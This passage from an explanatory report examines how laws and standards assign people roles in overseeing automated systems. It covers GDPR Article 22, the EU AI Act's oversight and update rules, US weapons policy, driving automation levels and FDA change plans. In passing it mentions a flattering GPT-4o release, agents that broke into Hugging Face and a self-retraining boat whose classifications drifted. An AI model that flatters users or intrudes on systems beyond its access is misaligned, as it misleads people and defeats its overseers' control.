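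Robots allow a more exact comparison, because supervisors can count interventions. Researchers could randomly assign similar robots to stay frozen or receive gated updates, and supervise both groups equally closely. Each group would need about 9,400 hours of operation to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.25 interventions per 100 hours from 0.5. Twenty robots working eight hours a day would reach that total in about two months. The trial should run through several updates, or it will only compare two groups of frozen robots. If the updated group needs clearly more interventions, it shouldn't have the same autonomy cap as the frozen group. If it needs fewer, freezing a robot is the riskier choice, at least for problems that appear within two months.

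## How laws and standards assign the roles

A company that makes a learning robot can choose between a frozen model and gated updates, unless a regulator has already chosen for it. Legal texts forbid certain decisions unless a person takes part, require a way to stop the machine, or make the manufacturer submit its plans before the software changes, but few mention a loop. Each of these rules gives people a role in some of the grid's processes and none in others.

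### Decisions about people

The EU's data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), contains one of the clearest requirements for a person in the loop. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical case is a lender's website that refuses loan applications with no human involvement. The rule concerns piloting because it governs who makes the decision.

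An organisation may still let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. This puts an employee on the loop, but only when somebody objects. If a lender's software wrongly refuses 50 people and five of them object, the reviewer can help at most those five. Checking a random sample of refusals would reveal some of the other mistakes, but Article 22 doesn't require it.

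The word "solely" seems to leave the loophole that Green found in similar rules, where somebody only has to press a button. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but claimed trade secrecy for the factors it used and their weights. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

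In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected the argument that only the bank makes a decision when it relies on a credit score from SCHUFA. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally wouldn't have the information.

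Whether this ruling applies depends on how much the score affects the outcome, so a bank employee's signature doesn't protect SCHUFA. But the judges gave no figure for "strongly". The ruling clearly applies if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it may not if the bank's staff look at other evidence and refuse 60. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the staff are careless, because they might agree with an accurate score after checking it properly.

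The UK has since rewritten its version of the rule. Under *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision counts as solely automated if no person has any "meaningful" involvement in it. The assessment must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. This test covers decisions in which an employee only presses a button, but regulators and courts still have to work out what counts as meaningful. The European Commission also proposed changing the EU's Article 22, but a draft compromise between national governments appeared to have dropped the change by March 2026, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

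### Overseers of high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main rules on oversight to "high-risk" systems. These include software for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article names automation bias and requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

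Article 14 puts people at least on the loop of supervision. The amount of oversight it requires depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so people don't have to approve each output or watch all the time. It would therefore let an employer's software reject job applicants by itself, if somebody could monitor and overrule it. The employer would still need an exception under the data protection law.

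Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must be able to intervene or what share of errors they must catch. A working stop button could still be useless to someone who has 1.2 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press the button. A regulator could argue that such a system fails the requirement for effective oversight. The technical standards meant to make the law's requirements more precise are late.

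Article 14 requires an approval gate only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium's cameras sometimes mistake a fan for a man banned from the ground, and each guard, comparing the pictures alone, would confirm one in five of these false matches. If the guards' mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25, but if the second guard copies the first, the figure remains one in five.

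Even guards who don't confer may make the same mistakes, because the system's false matches will tend to be people who look like somebody on the list. The act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets both people work for the same organisation and lets one of them be the system's operator. That makes it easier to find a second person, but also makes it more likely that one will copy the other. Requiring both to agree also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each guard independently rejects a tenth of them by mistake, the pair will miss 19%.

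The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match is especially likely to deprive someone of their liberty or their right to enter a country. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

### Later dates and older systems

None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said they postponed the duties because standards were late and countries were taking time to set up the bodies that assess compliance.

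High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer who installs recruitment software in November 2027 might therefore never need a version that satisfies Article 14. The exemption also gives the software's maker a reason to avoid major redesigns, including those that would correct a fault.

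The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many factory robots, to a list of products that the AI Act mostly doesn't regulate directly. The EU intends to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. Until it does, Article 14 won't determine whether an assembly-line robot needs an operator's approval or just a stop button.

### Weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. The main US rule for them is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, US officials avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon depends on constant human input. A US delegation to the United Nations argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises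 little judgement, and that automation can sometimes carry out a person's judgement.

The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. The 2023 text permits weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The exceptions include weapons that defend ships and bases against fast or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

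Every weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the system is changed after the initial operational tests, it must be checked again.

The directive therefore requires people to be in the loop when officials approve a weapon, but it doesn't specify their role in an attack. An officer who sets a drone's limits hours in advance and one who approves each strike could both be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgement. This flexibility makes sense because the directive covers both ships' guns and drones, but it makes a violation hard to prove. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, which can rewrite it.

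A group of government experts has discussed an international rule on autonomous weapons since 2017, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2023 it agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. This gives people a role in programming, but each state decides when limits are necessary.

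A draft from May 2025 goes further and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", from the phrase campaigners prefer, "meaningful human control". In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to three for further consultations, but its votes don't bind the expert group. The group is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its task is only to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, so states would still have to negotiate any treaty even if the conference succeeds.

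### Driving levels

Carmakers and regulators describe automated driving with six levels drawn up by SAE International, an engineering organisation. The levels specify what the person does while the system is on:

| Level | Piloting | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives; the car may give warnings or brake briefly | Drive |
| 1 | The car either steers or controls its speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
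| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed | Watch the road the whole time |
| 3 | The car drives in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | The car drives in limited conditions | Nothing; the car can stop safely by itself |
| 5 | The car drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

On the grid, a driver is in the loop of supervision at level 2, on it at level 3, and out of it at levels 4 and 5. The levels describe a car's design, so a level 2 car stays at level 2 even if its driver falls asleep and nobody is supervising it. The scale is not a law, but it affects who gets the blame after a crash.

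UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply, sets requirements for level 3. It covers cars that keep to their lane on motorways and similar roads, and has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023. The driver may look away but must remain available. The car checks for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and must have detected at least two kinds in the past 30 seconds.

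When the car asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins, except in an emergency such as a serious fault. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took under 3 seconds on average to take over, so most people should have enough time.

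Unlike Article 14, Regulation 157 sets times. It can do so because it covers one kind of machine in a narrow setting. A stopping time that suits a motorway would be meaningless for recruitment software.

Regulators have also begun to write rules for cars that have no driver to fall back on. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a broader regulation under which manufacturers would have to present a safety case and monitor their cars in use. The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* contrasts the US military directive with US transport guidance from 2018, which no longer assumed that a car needs a human driver. Some states still required one in test cars.

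### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car drove through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

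Tesla blamed McGee, who had also kept the car from braking automatically by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed nearly three quarters of the total, although it was a third at fault. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

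The jury didn't accept that a driver's duty to supervise relieves the manufacturer of responsibility for a system that makes supervision harder. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The results are compatible because a civil jury can divide fault by percentages, while a prosecutor has to decide whether each party committed a crime.

A system that splits fault this way may discourage manufacturers from using the driver as a moral crumple zone. But one jury set these percentages for one crash, and they don't bind other courts. Another jury might give more weight to the fact that McGee had his foot on the accelerator.

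### Changes approved in advance

A learning system may change after a regulator has approved it, but if every update needed a new approval, patients might wait months for an improvement.

A US law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and how it will control their risks. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application.

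Suppose a company sells software that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles. It plans to retrain the software every three months on new photographs and release an update only if the software still detects at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed test set. The FDA reviews this plan once. If the company later wants the software to diagnose eczema, the company needs to submit a new application to the FDA, because that change isn't in the plan.

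FDA guidance allows both manual and automatic updates under such a plan. The regulator is in the loop when it approves the plan, but a later update may reach patients after passing only a test. If the test set contains few pictures of dark skin, the software could get worse for people with dark skin and still pass every three months. FDA reviewers can look for such gaps before any update goes out, whereas OpenAI alone judged its own tests when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

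The law also makes it harder for quality to decline from one product to the next. US manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA cleared before those changes.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that learn. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but *Article 43*, in its wording before the Omnibus, exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and documented for the original assessment. *Recital 128*, in the act's preamble, adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

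The protection this provides depends on what a maker can determine in advance. The port's supplier could have documented that the survey boat would retrain itself every night, but not that it would start to classify kayaks as driftwood. The exemption covers changes to a system "and its performance", so a maker should have to set limits on the results as well as describe the method. Another article requires makers to reduce the risk that a system's biased output feeds back into its later learning, as happened on the boat.

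The AI Act differs most from the American rule in who checks the plan. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, makers assess their own systems without an outside body. So the company that wants to change the software also decides whether its plan for changing it is good enough. Regulators can investigate later, but by then people may have lost jobs or loans.

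### The arrangements on the grid

A blank cell in this table means that the law or standard gives people no particular role in that process. A company's general duty to make a safe product doesn't count as a role, because the company could meet it without putting a person in any loop.

| Arrangement | Programming | Piloting | Supervision | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | | In the loop for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | On the loop under an exception, if the affected person asks | |
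| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 43 | | In the loop for remote biometric matches, with exceptions | On the loop: people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Substantial changes outside the assessed plan need a new assessment |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | In the loop: senior officials approve most autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" judgement, with no fixed role | On the loop: a weapon that can't keep to its limits must stop or ask the operator | Changes need renewed checks |
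| UN expert group, 2023 | In the loop: states should set limits when necessary | | | |
| Driving levels | | In the loop at level 0, out of it by level 3 | In the loop at level 2, on it at level 3, out of it at levels 4 and 5 | |
| UN Regulation 157 | | Out of the loop until a takeover | On the loop: the driver must stay available | Updates that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| US medical-device change plans | | | | In the loop for the plan; an automatic test may pass each update |

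The entry on updates under Regulation 157 comes from a companion rule, Regulation 156, which makes manufacturers check whether new software affects a car's approval.

The law covers supervision best. As many rules cover piloting, but they are weaker, since the two EU rules require a person's decision only for certain acts, the US directive doesn't specify who pilots, and Regulation 157 lets the driver stop piloting. The rules on supervision usually give someone a specific power, such as stopping the machine, but only Regulation 157 addresses in any detail whether that person could use it in time.

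Programming has the fewest entries in the table. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their products and keep technical records, but these duties fall on companies. None of the texts in the table requires a person to have read the code. That mattered less when a company's own staff wrote all of it, but a manufacturer can now be fully responsible for a program that none of its employees has read.

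A regulator could close part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to name a person who must predict how the program will behave before examiners test it. This would be more useful than a signature confirming that an engineer had reviewed a million lines of code.

The entries for learning deal mainly with changes to products that have already passed tests or an assessment. They don't cover what a new model does while a developer is still training and testing it. Article 14 of the AI Act applies only while a system is in use, and the Act excludes most research, testing and development before release. Even if a European company had been running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, Article 14 would not have required anyone to watch them.
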